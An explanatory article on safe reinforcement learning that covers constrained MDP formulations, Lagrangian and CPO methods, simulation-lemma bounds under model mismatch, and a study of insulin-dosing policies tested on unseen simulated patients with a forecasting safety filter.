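# Testing safe reinforcement learning under model mismatch, disturbances and unseen starting states

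## What does a safe reinforcement learning method claim?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep some measure of harm within a limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives the example of a heating controller, which should use as little energy as possible without letting the rooms get uncomfortable. Other intended uses include self-driving cars and robots that operate near people, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) noted that most applications of reinforcement learning had so far been simulations.

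Instead of setting a separate limit on harm, a designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and let an ordinary learning method maximize the difference. But the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot sought the reward and broke the limit by a wide margin. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that designers cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training, and that the requirement should be a separate constraint.

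### The formal problem

As an example, a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop (speed squared over twice the deceleration, 100/10). The *state* describes the system at a given moment, here by the distance to the wall and the speed. The *action* is how hard to brake. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. For the vehicle, they are the equations of motion with a maximum braking deceleration of 5 m/s². An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. Each step yields a *reward*, a number for progress on the task, and a *cost*, a number for unsafe states or actions. In this example, the cost is 1 at any step in which the vehicle touches the wall and 0 otherwise.

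Suppose a learned policy brakes fully once the wall is 12 m away and keeps braking until the vehicle stops. An engineer tests it in the simulator used for training, starting the vehicle well over 12 m from the wall. The vehicle stops with 2 m to spare, the total cost is zero, and the policy passes. A method's *nominal model* is the simulator or set of equations used to train or design it, and a test on that model is a nominal test.

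Most of the field states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. In symbols, the task is to find the policy π that achieves

> maximize R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
>
> subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,
>
> where s₀ ∼ ρ, aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ∼ P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

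Here r is the reward, c is the cost, P is the dynamics, and ρ is the *starting-state distribution*, the probability distribution from which each episode's first state is drawn. E is the average over everything random in an episode, including the first state. The *budget* d is the most cost that may accumulate on average. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same definition with different letters, and the definition has changed very little since Achiam and colleagues used it.

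Discounting gives later safety violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 adds only about 5 per cent of its cost to the sum. Some papers, such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead sum undiscounted costs over an episode of fixed length. On Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks built by Ray and colleagues, the usual budget is a total cost of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that permits an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

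### Constraints that go by the name of safety

A budget on expected cost limits only the average, so policies that behave very differently can meet it. Suppose every unsafe step costs 1, without discounting, and the budget is 25. A policy that spends 25 steps in the danger zone in every episode meets the budget exactly, and so does one that spends 500 steps there in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest. Eckel and colleagues object to the expected-cost measure because it treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They draw two paths past a forbidden area that have similar total costs, though one stays inside for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They propose reporting the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode's length, alongside the total cost.

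A much stricter constraint requires c(sₜ, aₜ) to stay at or below a threshold at every step t, with probability 1. Most people would expect this of a vehicle that has to avoid a wall. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that covers both control theory and reinforcement learning, puts such hard constraints at the top of a three-level scale. The expected-cost budget of the CMDP is at the bottom, among the methods that only encourage safety.

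A bound on the probability of violation lies between them, and its exact wording matters. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives a version that bounds the probability that at least one step in an episode is unsafe. Brunke and colleagues instead bound the probability of a violation at each step. These two versions can differ widely. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the whole episode is safe with a probability of only 0.37. Gu and colleagues list another version, which bounds the probability that the *total* cost exceeds the budget. The word "violation" is also ambiguous. A policy with a total cost of 20 under a budget of 25 may have breached a step-by-step constraint twenty times without breaching its budget.

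Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. That probability cannot exceed the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which equals the expected number. A policy with an expected 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore enters an unsafe state in at most one episode in a hundred. The customary budget of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can never exceed 1. A policy can stay within that budget and still be unsafe in every episode.

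When the cost budget is zero, these distinctions disappear, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports an experiment with a zero budget on Safety Gym. Lagrangian methods, the standard choice, could no longer reach a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. A stricter constraint can therefore reduce reward, and papers that report both high reward and "safety" have often achieved that reward by using a looser constraint.

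The nominal braking test cannot distinguish between these constraints. The test is deterministic and the vehicle never touches the wall, so the average cost is zero, no step violates a constraint, and the probability of contact is zero.

### Safe at the end, or safe all along

It also matters which policy has to meet the constraint. Learning produces a long series of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, use "safe deployment" when only the final policy must meet the constraint and "safe exploration" when every policy in the series must. A learner that ends up braking at 12 m may well have tried 9 m during training, and a vehicle that starts to brake 9 m from the wall hits it at about 3.2 m/s. That collision is harmless in a simulator, but on a test track it would damage the vehicle.

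*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) shows how long the unsafe period can last. Its experiments trained each method for 5 million steps on Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. Two established methods, constrained policy optimization and LAMBDA, needed roughly 1.5 million steps to meet the budget of 25, while the paper's own method, CERL, stayed within it throughout. CERL's developers made this comparison themselves, but the general point doesn't depend on which method won. The final costs alone would hardly have revealed the difference. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the final policy's reward, its cost against the budget, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

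Offline learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data, avoids the issue because the learner never acts on the system during training. The policy's first real episode is then the first time its safety can fail.

### How the main methods work

*Lagrangian methods* turn the budget into a price. They put a multiplier λ on cost and look for

> min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of R(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

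In practice, the learner repeatedly improves the policy under the current Lagrange multiplier, measures the cost, and then changes the multiplier in proportion to C(π) − d, never letting it fall below zero. The penalty on cost therefore grows when the policy exceeds the limit d and shrinks when it stays under. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can update the policy, hence names such as PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. Because the multiplier always lags behind the policy's behaviour, the cost tends to swing around the limit, and Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the constraint.

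*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed, tries to do better at every update. It considers only policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as the trust region, and within it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. The estimates rely on states that the current policy visited, so the true cost of the new policy can overshoot. The overshoot has a proven ceiling:

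> C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in that state. Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the added term about 1,400 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.07. The theory also assumes that the first policy keeps to the budget. Wachi and colleagues' table of methods lists no safety guarantee for CPO or for the common Lagrangian methods. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), or PCPO, is a closely related method that takes a step to improve the reward and then projects the result back onto the policies that satisfy the constraint.

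In experiments, which method best keeps to its cost limit has varied with the tasks. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the cost close to the limit on their running and gathering tasks, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. Two years later, Ray, Achiam and colleagues tested both kinds of method on Safety Gym and were surprised to find that CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

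A *safety filter*, or shield, works at run time and doesn't change how the policy is trained. It checks each action the policy selects and replaces any it classifies as unsafe, often with the nearest action it classifies as safe. A filter for the vehicle could compute the stopping distance from the current speed and apply full braking as soon as the remaining distance falls to that value. Xu and colleagues report that filters of this kind reached zero violations in certain environments, but that their guarantee depends on predicting the next state precisely, which limits it to linear or otherwise simple dynamics. The vehicle's filter would predict the stopping distance using the nominal model's braking deceleration of 5 m/s². *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, covers filters alongside Lagrangian methods and CPO, and designers can combine them.

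### The five parts of a claim

Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions in the problem statement. In their own problem statement, the next state depends on the present state, the action and a *disturbance*, which is an outside influence that the policy does not choose. The disturbance and the first state each have a distribution, and the constraint takes one of the forms on their scale. They also split the true dynamics into a nominal part, which the designer knows beforehand, and an unknown remainder. The claim "this method is safe" is therefore definite only when five things are specified: the dynamics, the disturbance, the first state, the constraint and the phase of learning.

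The full claim for the vehicle is that, under the finished policy, it does not touch the wall at any step if its brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s², no outside force acts on it, and it starts at 10 m/s from well over 12 m away. Any part of this claim could have been different.

| Part of the claim | In the nominal braking test | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No contact with the wall at any step | A required clearance of 3 m |
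| Dynamics | Full braking at 5 m/s² | Weaker brakes |
| Disturbances | None | A tailwind |
| Starting states | 10 m/s, well beyond 12 m | A faster or a nearer start |
| Phase of learning | Finished policy | The policies that came before it |

Safety Gym draws a new layout of obstacles for every episode so that a policy cannot succeed by memorizing one path, and a typical evaluation averages over 50 or 100 episodes. This is a real strength, because the "one value" in such a test is a distribution and not a single run. But the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts, and the robot and its physics stay the same. Another thousand episodes of this kind would make the average more precise but would not test a robot with worn brakes. Final scores can also depend on how the trained policy is run. For its final scores, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with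 Trajectory Optimization* replaced the policy's random actions with their mean and adjusted a safety multiplier that had been constant in training, which reduced the number of safety errors. Its scores describe that version of the policy on those tasks.

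## How much can a change in the dynamics add to the cost?

Suppose the vehicle in the braking example carries a load that raises its mass by 25 per cent, while its brakes deliver the same force. Full braking now slows it by 4 m/s² (5/1.25), so it needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. The policy still starts to brake at 12 m, so the vehicle hits the wall at 2 m/s (√(100 − 2 × 4 × 12)). With up to 20 per cent of extra mass, the same policy would have stopped in time.

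A change in the dynamics is a case of *model mismatch*, a difference between the nominal model and the system on which the policy runs. The *simulation lemma* bounds how much cost a mismatch of a given size can add. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. Most papers state it for reward, but the same argument applies to cost.

### The simulation lemma for cost

Let P be the nominal dynamics and Q the real ones. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Assume that for every state and action, the next-state distributions under P and Q are at most ε apart in total variation, and that each step costs between 0 and c_max. Let V_P(s) and V_Q(s) be the expected discounted costs of running the same policy from state s under P and Q.

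The expected cost from a state is the cost of the present step plus γ times the expected cost from the next state. The present step costs the same on both systems, so it drops out of the difference:

> V_Q(s) − V_P(s) = γ E[ Σ Q(s′ | s, a) V_Q(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_P(s′) ],

where the sums run over next states s′ and E averages over the policy's choice of action a. Adding and subtracting Σ Q(s′ | s, a) V_P(s′) splits the bracket in two:

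> V_Q(s) − V_P(s) = γ E[ Σ Q(s′ | s, a) (V_Q(s′) − V_P(s′)) + Σ (Q(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V_P(s′) ].

The first sum is an average of the gaps at the next state. It cannot exceed Δ, the largest gap between V_Q and V_P at any state. The second sum is the effect of one misdirected step. V_P lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), the cost of paying c_max for ever, so moving a share ε of the probability changes its average by at most ε c_max/(1 − γ). Together these give

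> Δ ≤ γ Δ + γ ε c_max / (1 − γ), and therefore Δ ≤ γ c_max ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, and the largest possible cost is 100. If a simulator sends one transition in a thousand to the wrong state, the true cost can therefore exceed the simulated cost by almost a tenth of the maximum. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears in the bound because about that many steps carry significant weight after discounting, and each can go wrong. The other appears because a wrong step can raise the cost of every later step.

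The proof overcounts, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain. It lets the dynamics misdirect a fresh share ε of the whole probability at every step, although some of that probability has already gone astray. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead, which after t steps is still at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. For cost, their method gives

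> Δ ≤ γ c_max ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ].

No smaller bound is possible, because one pair of systems attains this one exactly. In the nominal system, the policy stays forever in a state with zero cost. In the real system, it has probability ε at each step of moving to a state that costs c_max per step and that it can never leave. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.001 and c_max = 1.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible cost | Added cost, simulation lemma | Added cost, exact worst case |
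|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

A one-step error that is negligible over short episodes can account for half of the possible cost over long ones. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve how simulators learn, since a sharper analysis of the gap would bring little further improvement.

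### Why the bound is usually loose

Few real systems behave like the trap with no exit. The lemma also uses the largest error over all states and actions, including ones the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that instead uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the approximate model, but with an extra factor of 2. Large simulator errors at 40 m/s then don't affect a prediction about a vehicle that never exceeds 10 m/s.

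An example in *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on moving safe policies from simulators to robots, shows how far the simulation lemma's bound can exceed the true added cost. Each episode starts with one choice between two actions, which leads permanently to one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. The action with the higher expected reward leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε in simulation and ½ + 2ε on the real system. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the expected cost is 50.49 in simulation and 51.48 in reality. The simulation lemma allows for an extra cost of 99, a hundred times the true difference of 0.99, because it cannot account for the error mattering only once per episode. Even this small difference breaks the constraint, though, because *SPiDR* sets the budget at exactly the simulated cost.

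A policy whose cost on the nominal model equals the budget will exceed it under any mismatch that raises cost, and training for reward usually brings a policy close to that limit. If the discounted budget is 25 and the nominal cost is 24, the simulation lemma guarantees safety only for an ε up to about 0.0001, or one misdirected transition in ten thousand.

The lemma gives no useful bound for the braking vehicle. The vehicle's motion is deterministic, so a single next state has probability 1 in each system. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 10 m/s, the nominal vehicle travels at 9.5 m/s and the loaded one at 9.6 m/s. Because these states differ, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. It would still be 1 if the loaded vehicle were only a gram heavier than the nominal one.

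A distance that takes account of how far apart the states lie avoids this problem. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, measure the least cost of moving the probability from where one model puts it to where the other does. Total variation is the special case in which every move costs the same, however short. As and colleagues use a related measure, the Wasserstein distance, and prove that

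> real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ L / (1 − γ) × average distance over the states and actions visited in simulation.

L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The proof assumes that L is finite, but for the vehicle it isn't. At 12 m from the wall, nominal brakes can stop the vehicle from 10.95 m/s but not from 10.96 m/s, so the expected future cost jumps from zero to a positive number between two almost identical states. Hard contact constraints often cause such jumps, and engineers have to find where they occur by testing.

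### What kind of mismatch to test

Extra mass is easy to test because the simulator already has a number for it. Mass, friction coefficients, limb lengths and motor strength are all *physical parameters*. Other mismatches are effects that the equations leave out, such as a delay between command and braking, or friction in a joint that the simulator treats as frictionless. No setting of the existing parameters reproduces these effects in general. Suppose the vehicle has its nominal mass but its brakes respond 0.25 s late. From 10 m/s it covers 2.5 m before it starts to slow and then another 10 m, so it stops in 12.5 m, the same distance as the loaded vehicle. From 5 m/s, though, the vehicle with late brakes needs 3.75 m and the loaded vehicle only about 3.1 m. An engineer who raised the simulated mass to match the delay at 10 m/s would therefore underestimate the stopping distance at lower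 speeds. Testing the delay requires a simulator that includes it, or the real machine.

The added cost also depends on whether the mismatch stays fixed during an episode. A load usually stays fixed, while brakes fade as they heat up. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a two-state example in which change is much worse than any constant error. The system earns a reward whenever it stays where it is. One model always sends it to the first state and the other always sends it to the second. If either model applies throughout, the system moves at most once and then earns a reward at every step. If the two models alternate, it moves at every step and earns nothing. If we instead charge 1 for each move and set γ = 0.99, the total cost from the first state is 0 under one constant model, 1 under the other, and 100 when they alternate. A sweep over constant parameters would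 give a worst cost of 1.

As an exception, Grand-Clément shows that changing dynamics are no worse than constant ones if the policy depends only on the current state and the set of possible models is *rectangular*. In a rectangular set, the model error for one state-action pair does not restrict the error for any other. Physical parameters seldom meet this condition, because a single parameter, such as a vehicle's mass, affects the motion at every speed. A test should therefore include cells in which the parameter changes during the episode, at a rate that is possible in the real system.

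Finally, the effect of a mismatch can depend on whether the policy can detect it. With a reading from a load sensor, the policy could learn to brake earlier when the vehicle is heavy. The policy in the example receives only distance and speed, so it brakes at 12 m whatever the load. A policy with memory could infer a hidden mass from how the vehicle responded to earlier commands. In the example, that would help only if the policy tested the brakes lightly on the approach, because once it brakes fully it has no stronger action left.

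Grand-Clément gives an example of how much memory can help a policy. One of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the policy does not know which. Without memory, the policy can guarantee the good state only half the time, by choosing at random. With memory, if the dynamics are constant, it learns the right action from its first attempt and chooses correctly from then on. If the dynamics can switch before every attempt, memory does not help. A test report should therefore state which parameters the policy observes, whether it has memory, and whether that memory carries over between episodes. Otherwise, a policy that reads the load from the simulator could look robust in tests and then fail on a vehicle without a load sensor.

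### Designing a parameter sweep

In a parameter sweep, the tester freezes the trained policy and runs it on a series of systems that differ in known ways. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, and knew of no earlier study of how mismatch affects constraints at test time. They trained policies for ten simulated tasks on the nominal system, then changed one physical parameter in each, such as the length of a pole that a cart must keep upright. They measured the *overshoot*, the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. In the sweeps they show, reward fell and overshoot rose as the parameter moved away from its nominal value.

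The same paper compares training methods, some of which used three altered values of a parameter. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the resulting policies on nine other values, or ten for the four-legged robot, so that no method could pass because it was trained on the exact test systems. They chose both sets by hand, which they call common practice and defend by saying that practitioners know their field.

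Domain knowledge is more useful when it is written down as a range with a reason. If a vehicle weighs 1,000 kg empty and may carry 250 kg, the range for mass is 1,000 to 1,250 kg, regardless of which masses the policy can handle. If the brake manufacturer promises a force within 10 per cent of the stated value, the range for brake force is that value plus or minus 10 per cent. Where no tolerance exists, the range can come from repeated measurements on the real machine, widened to allow for wear between inspections.

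The tester should fix these ranges, the constraint and the pass mark before looking at any results. Otherwise, a tester who has seen the vehicle hit the wall with 25 per cent extra mass could find a reason to end the sweep at 20 per cent.

The sweep should also extend beyond the values used in training. Suppose a second policy was trained on masses from 1,000 to 1,150 kg. Tests inside that range show whether it can handle masses between the ones it encountered in training. Masses from 1,150 to 1,250 kg are outside its training range but inside the stated range, so it has to pass there too. A failure above 1,250 kg doesn't refute the claim, but it shows the engineer how much margin there is. Knowing that the original policy fails just above 1,200 kg is more useful than knowing only that it fails, because an operator could then limit the load to 150 kg.

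Changing one parameter at a time shows which parameter matters, but it misses the effects of combined changes. The original vehicle stops in 11 m with 10 per cent more mass and in 11.1 m with 10 per cent less brake force. Both distances are within 12 m, so each single-parameter sweep passes. With both changes together, full braking decelerates the vehicle at 4.09 m/s², so it needs 12.2 m to stop and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

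Each combination of dynamics, disturbance and set of starting states is a *test cell*, and the number of cells grows quickly. Five parameters with five values each make 3,125 combinations, compared with 21 if only one parameter at a time leaves its nominal value. Testing the 32 combinations of extreme values and then a random sample from the interior of the ranges needs fewer tests than the full set. For the vehicle, one of these extreme combinations is enough, because stopping distance always rises with mass and falls with brake force. For a walking robot, testing only the extremes can miss the worst case, because the worst leg length may lie in the middle of the range, where it makes the robot sway in time with its steps.

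### Every model, or the average model?

A sweep yields one cost for each system, and the tester needs a rule for turning these into a verdict. The strict rule corresponds to the *robust constrained Markov decision process*, or robust CMDP, which replaces the single dynamics P with a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics:

> maximize over π the smallest R(π, P) for any P in 𝒫
>
> subject to C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in 𝒫.

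Queeney and colleagues point out that a policy that satisfies this constraint stays within the budget on every model in the set. Among such policies, the solution has the best worst-case reward. Mankowitz and colleagues also define a variant that keeps the strict constraint but maximizes reward on the nominal model alone. This variant suits tasks in which a mismatch threatens safety more than performance.

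The set can be a range of physical parameters, as in a sweep. *Fuz-RL* (2026) instead includes all next-state distributions within a chosen distance of the nominal one, separately for each state and action. Rectangular sets like this one make the worst case much easier to compute. But they also include some systems that could not exist, such as a vehicle that is heavy at 8 m/s and light at 7 m/s, and a policy may give up reward to guard against them.

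The lenient rule requires only that the *average* cost over the models stays within the budget. It matches *domain randomization*, the practice of training on many simulated systems whose physical parameters are drawn at random. As and colleagues write its constraint as

> E[ C(π, P) ] ≤ d, with P drawn from a chosen distribution over models.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode and is equally likely to work on any of four floors. Its expected cost is 10 on three of them and 60 on the fourth, which is wet. The average is 22.5, so the robot passes the lenient rule even though its expected cost on the wet floor is more than twice the budget.

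The right verdict depends on what the distribution represents. If one robot meets a different floor every day, 22.5 is its true long-run cost, and the average is the right test for an expected-cost budget. If the distribution represents the engineer's uncertainty about a single building, the robot will work on the same floor every day, and if that floor is wet, it will exceed the budget for as long as it runs. Most sim-to-real problems are of this second kind, so the average is the wrong test for them. With a budget of zero, the lenient rule is as strict as the other for every model with positive probability.

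The strict rule may also make policies too cautious. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest this about one of their walking tasks, where the robustly trained policies had costs far below the limit. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes domain randomization as risk-neutral and without robustness guarantees, and proposes measures that give more weight to bad models. One of these, conditional value at risk, averages over only the worst part of the distribution. The paper applies such measures at each transition during training, but a tester can apply the same idea to whole episodes. Over the worse half of the floors, the robot's average cost is 35, so it fails.

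A sweep cannot fully confirm the strict rule, because it tests a finite number of models and the set may hold infinitely many. Without an argument like the corner argument for the vehicle, the worst cost found is only a lower bound on the worst cost in the set. A single cell over budget is enough to refute the claim if the estimate is reliable.

Even a policy that meets the budget on every model in the set is not guaranteed to meet it on a system outside the set. In As and colleagues' two-action example, all the simulators gave the costly state the same probability, which was too low, so the strict rule would have allowed the same unsafe action as the average did. Their simulated racing-car task tests for this kind of error directly, because the test simulator includes effects that the training simulator lacks.

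## Do policies that are safe in training stay safe on systems they have not seen?

Blood glucose control in diabetes is a good test case for this question. Patients respond differently to the same dose of insulin because they differ in insulin sensitivity and in how fast they absorb food, and no sensor measures these parameters directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies on one simulated patient and tested them on others.

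### One patient in training, nine in the test

Their simulator has thirty virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. It covers three conditions: type 1 diabetes treated with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. In type 1 the body makes no insulin, while in type 2 it makes some but responds weakly to it. Every five minutes the policy recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of food, either of which may be zero. The simulator enforces some rules whatever the policy recommends, such as blocking insulin when measured glucose is below 70 mg/dL and allowing at most one dose an hour.

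For each age group and condition, each of eight algorithms trained a policy on patient 1 for 5 million steps, in episodes of one simulated day. The frozen policy then treated patients 2 to 10 for seven days. The algorithms were CPO, PCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian; RCPO, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward; CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost; and FOCOPS and CUP, which are related to CPO.

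Kwon and colleagues judge the policies mainly by two medical measures. *Time in range* is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index*, calculated with a standard formula, is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises to about 8 at 70 or 180 mg/dL and about 22 at 50 or 250 mg/dL. They give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of a safe result.

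| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
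| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms meet both marks on the training patient and miss both on the unseen patients. Their time in range falls by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, and a ten-point drop means 2.4 more hours a day outside the healthy range. The choice of algorithm matters less than the change of patient, because the seven are within 3.6 points of each other on unseen patients.

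PCPO is the exception, as its time in range rose by 2 points on the unseen patients. But its training had failed, and it kept even the training patient in range for little more than a third of the time. Ranking policies by the size of the gap alone would still put PCPO first, so a test report needs the scores on both the training system and the new systems.

### What else could explain the gap

The training episodes lasted one day and the test episodes seven. According to an appendix, the results on the training patient also come from seven-day episodes, so the longer run, in which errors could build up, affects both columns of the table and cannot by itself produce the difference between them. The design does not measure the effect of episode length, which would also require one-day results for both groups of patients. The results are percentages of time, which are easy to compare across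 episode lengths. A total cost would grow roughly sevenfold over seven days, and a budget set for one day would have to grow with it.

A harder objection is that patient 1 might be easier to treat than the others. The study trains no policy on patients 2 to 10, so we don't know how well a policy trained on patient 5, for example, would treat that patient. If it kept glucose in range 78 per cent of the time, most of the gap for patient 5 would come from physiology rather than poor transfer. The drop appears in the averages over three age groups and three conditions, and patient 1 is unlikely to be the easy case every time, but training a reference policy on each test patient would show how much of the drop comes from poor transfer.

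Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient, the narrowest training possible, because data on real patients are scarce. The safety learned on that patient did not carry over to nine others, but the study does not show how much safety would still be lost after training on five or ten patients.

In training, the algorithms had to keep an accumulated cost within a budget of 100, whereas the test reports time in range and risk. These are better measures for a patient, but a policy can miss the medical targets while staying within its cost budget. The table therefore shows a loss of medical safety but does not show whether the policies broke the constraint they were trained on. It would be useful to report the accumulated cost as well.

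Finally, the figures are averages over patients, so they could hide one patient who fares far worse than the rest, as with the warehouse robot's four floors.

### A filter that forecasts glucose

The same study tests a safety filter as a remedy. At each step, the filter pairs each of the policy's top-rated insulin doses with every possible amount of food and forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180, the filter lowers the probability of that action, but never to zero. The mildest penalty divides the action's odds by about 150. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter stops forecasting, blocks insulin and pushes the policy towards a rescue snack.

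The table lists the changes in time in range and coefficient of variation, in that order, when the filter is switched on for unseen patients. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, so a rise means less stable glucose.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
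| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 13 to 14 points, but these are for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in type 2 diabetes with a pump, the most favourable of the three conditions. Averaged over the conditions, CPO with the filter keeps unseen patients in range 86.9 per cent of the time, about the same as CPO without it on the training patient. CUP had the best training result of all, but with the filter it reaches only 79.3 per cent on unseen patients, ten points below that result. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the unfiltered scores implied by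 these results differ from those in the first table by up to 2.7 points.

Without a pump, the filter made glucose clearly less stable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues think the likely cause is the rescue food, which raises glucose abruptly, and consider the instability an acceptable trade-off for avoiding dangerous lows. That argument is reasonable for PPO-Lagrangian, which gained 4.5 points of time in range, but much weaker for the other two, which gained less than one point each.

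Low and high glucose also need separate counts. A simpler filter with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps, cut CPO's low-glucose events in type 1 patients from 12.4 to 1.8 per cent but raised high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 per cent. Testing only for low glucose would have missed that increase. The forecasting filter reduced both, to 5.5 and 0.2 per cent respectively. With PPO-Lagrangian, the fixed rules nearly doubled the risk index.

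### Why the filter depends on its forecasts

The filter comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during the two hours. An action whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε then keeps the true glucose at or above 70 with the same probability:

> true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ (70 + ε) − ε = 70.

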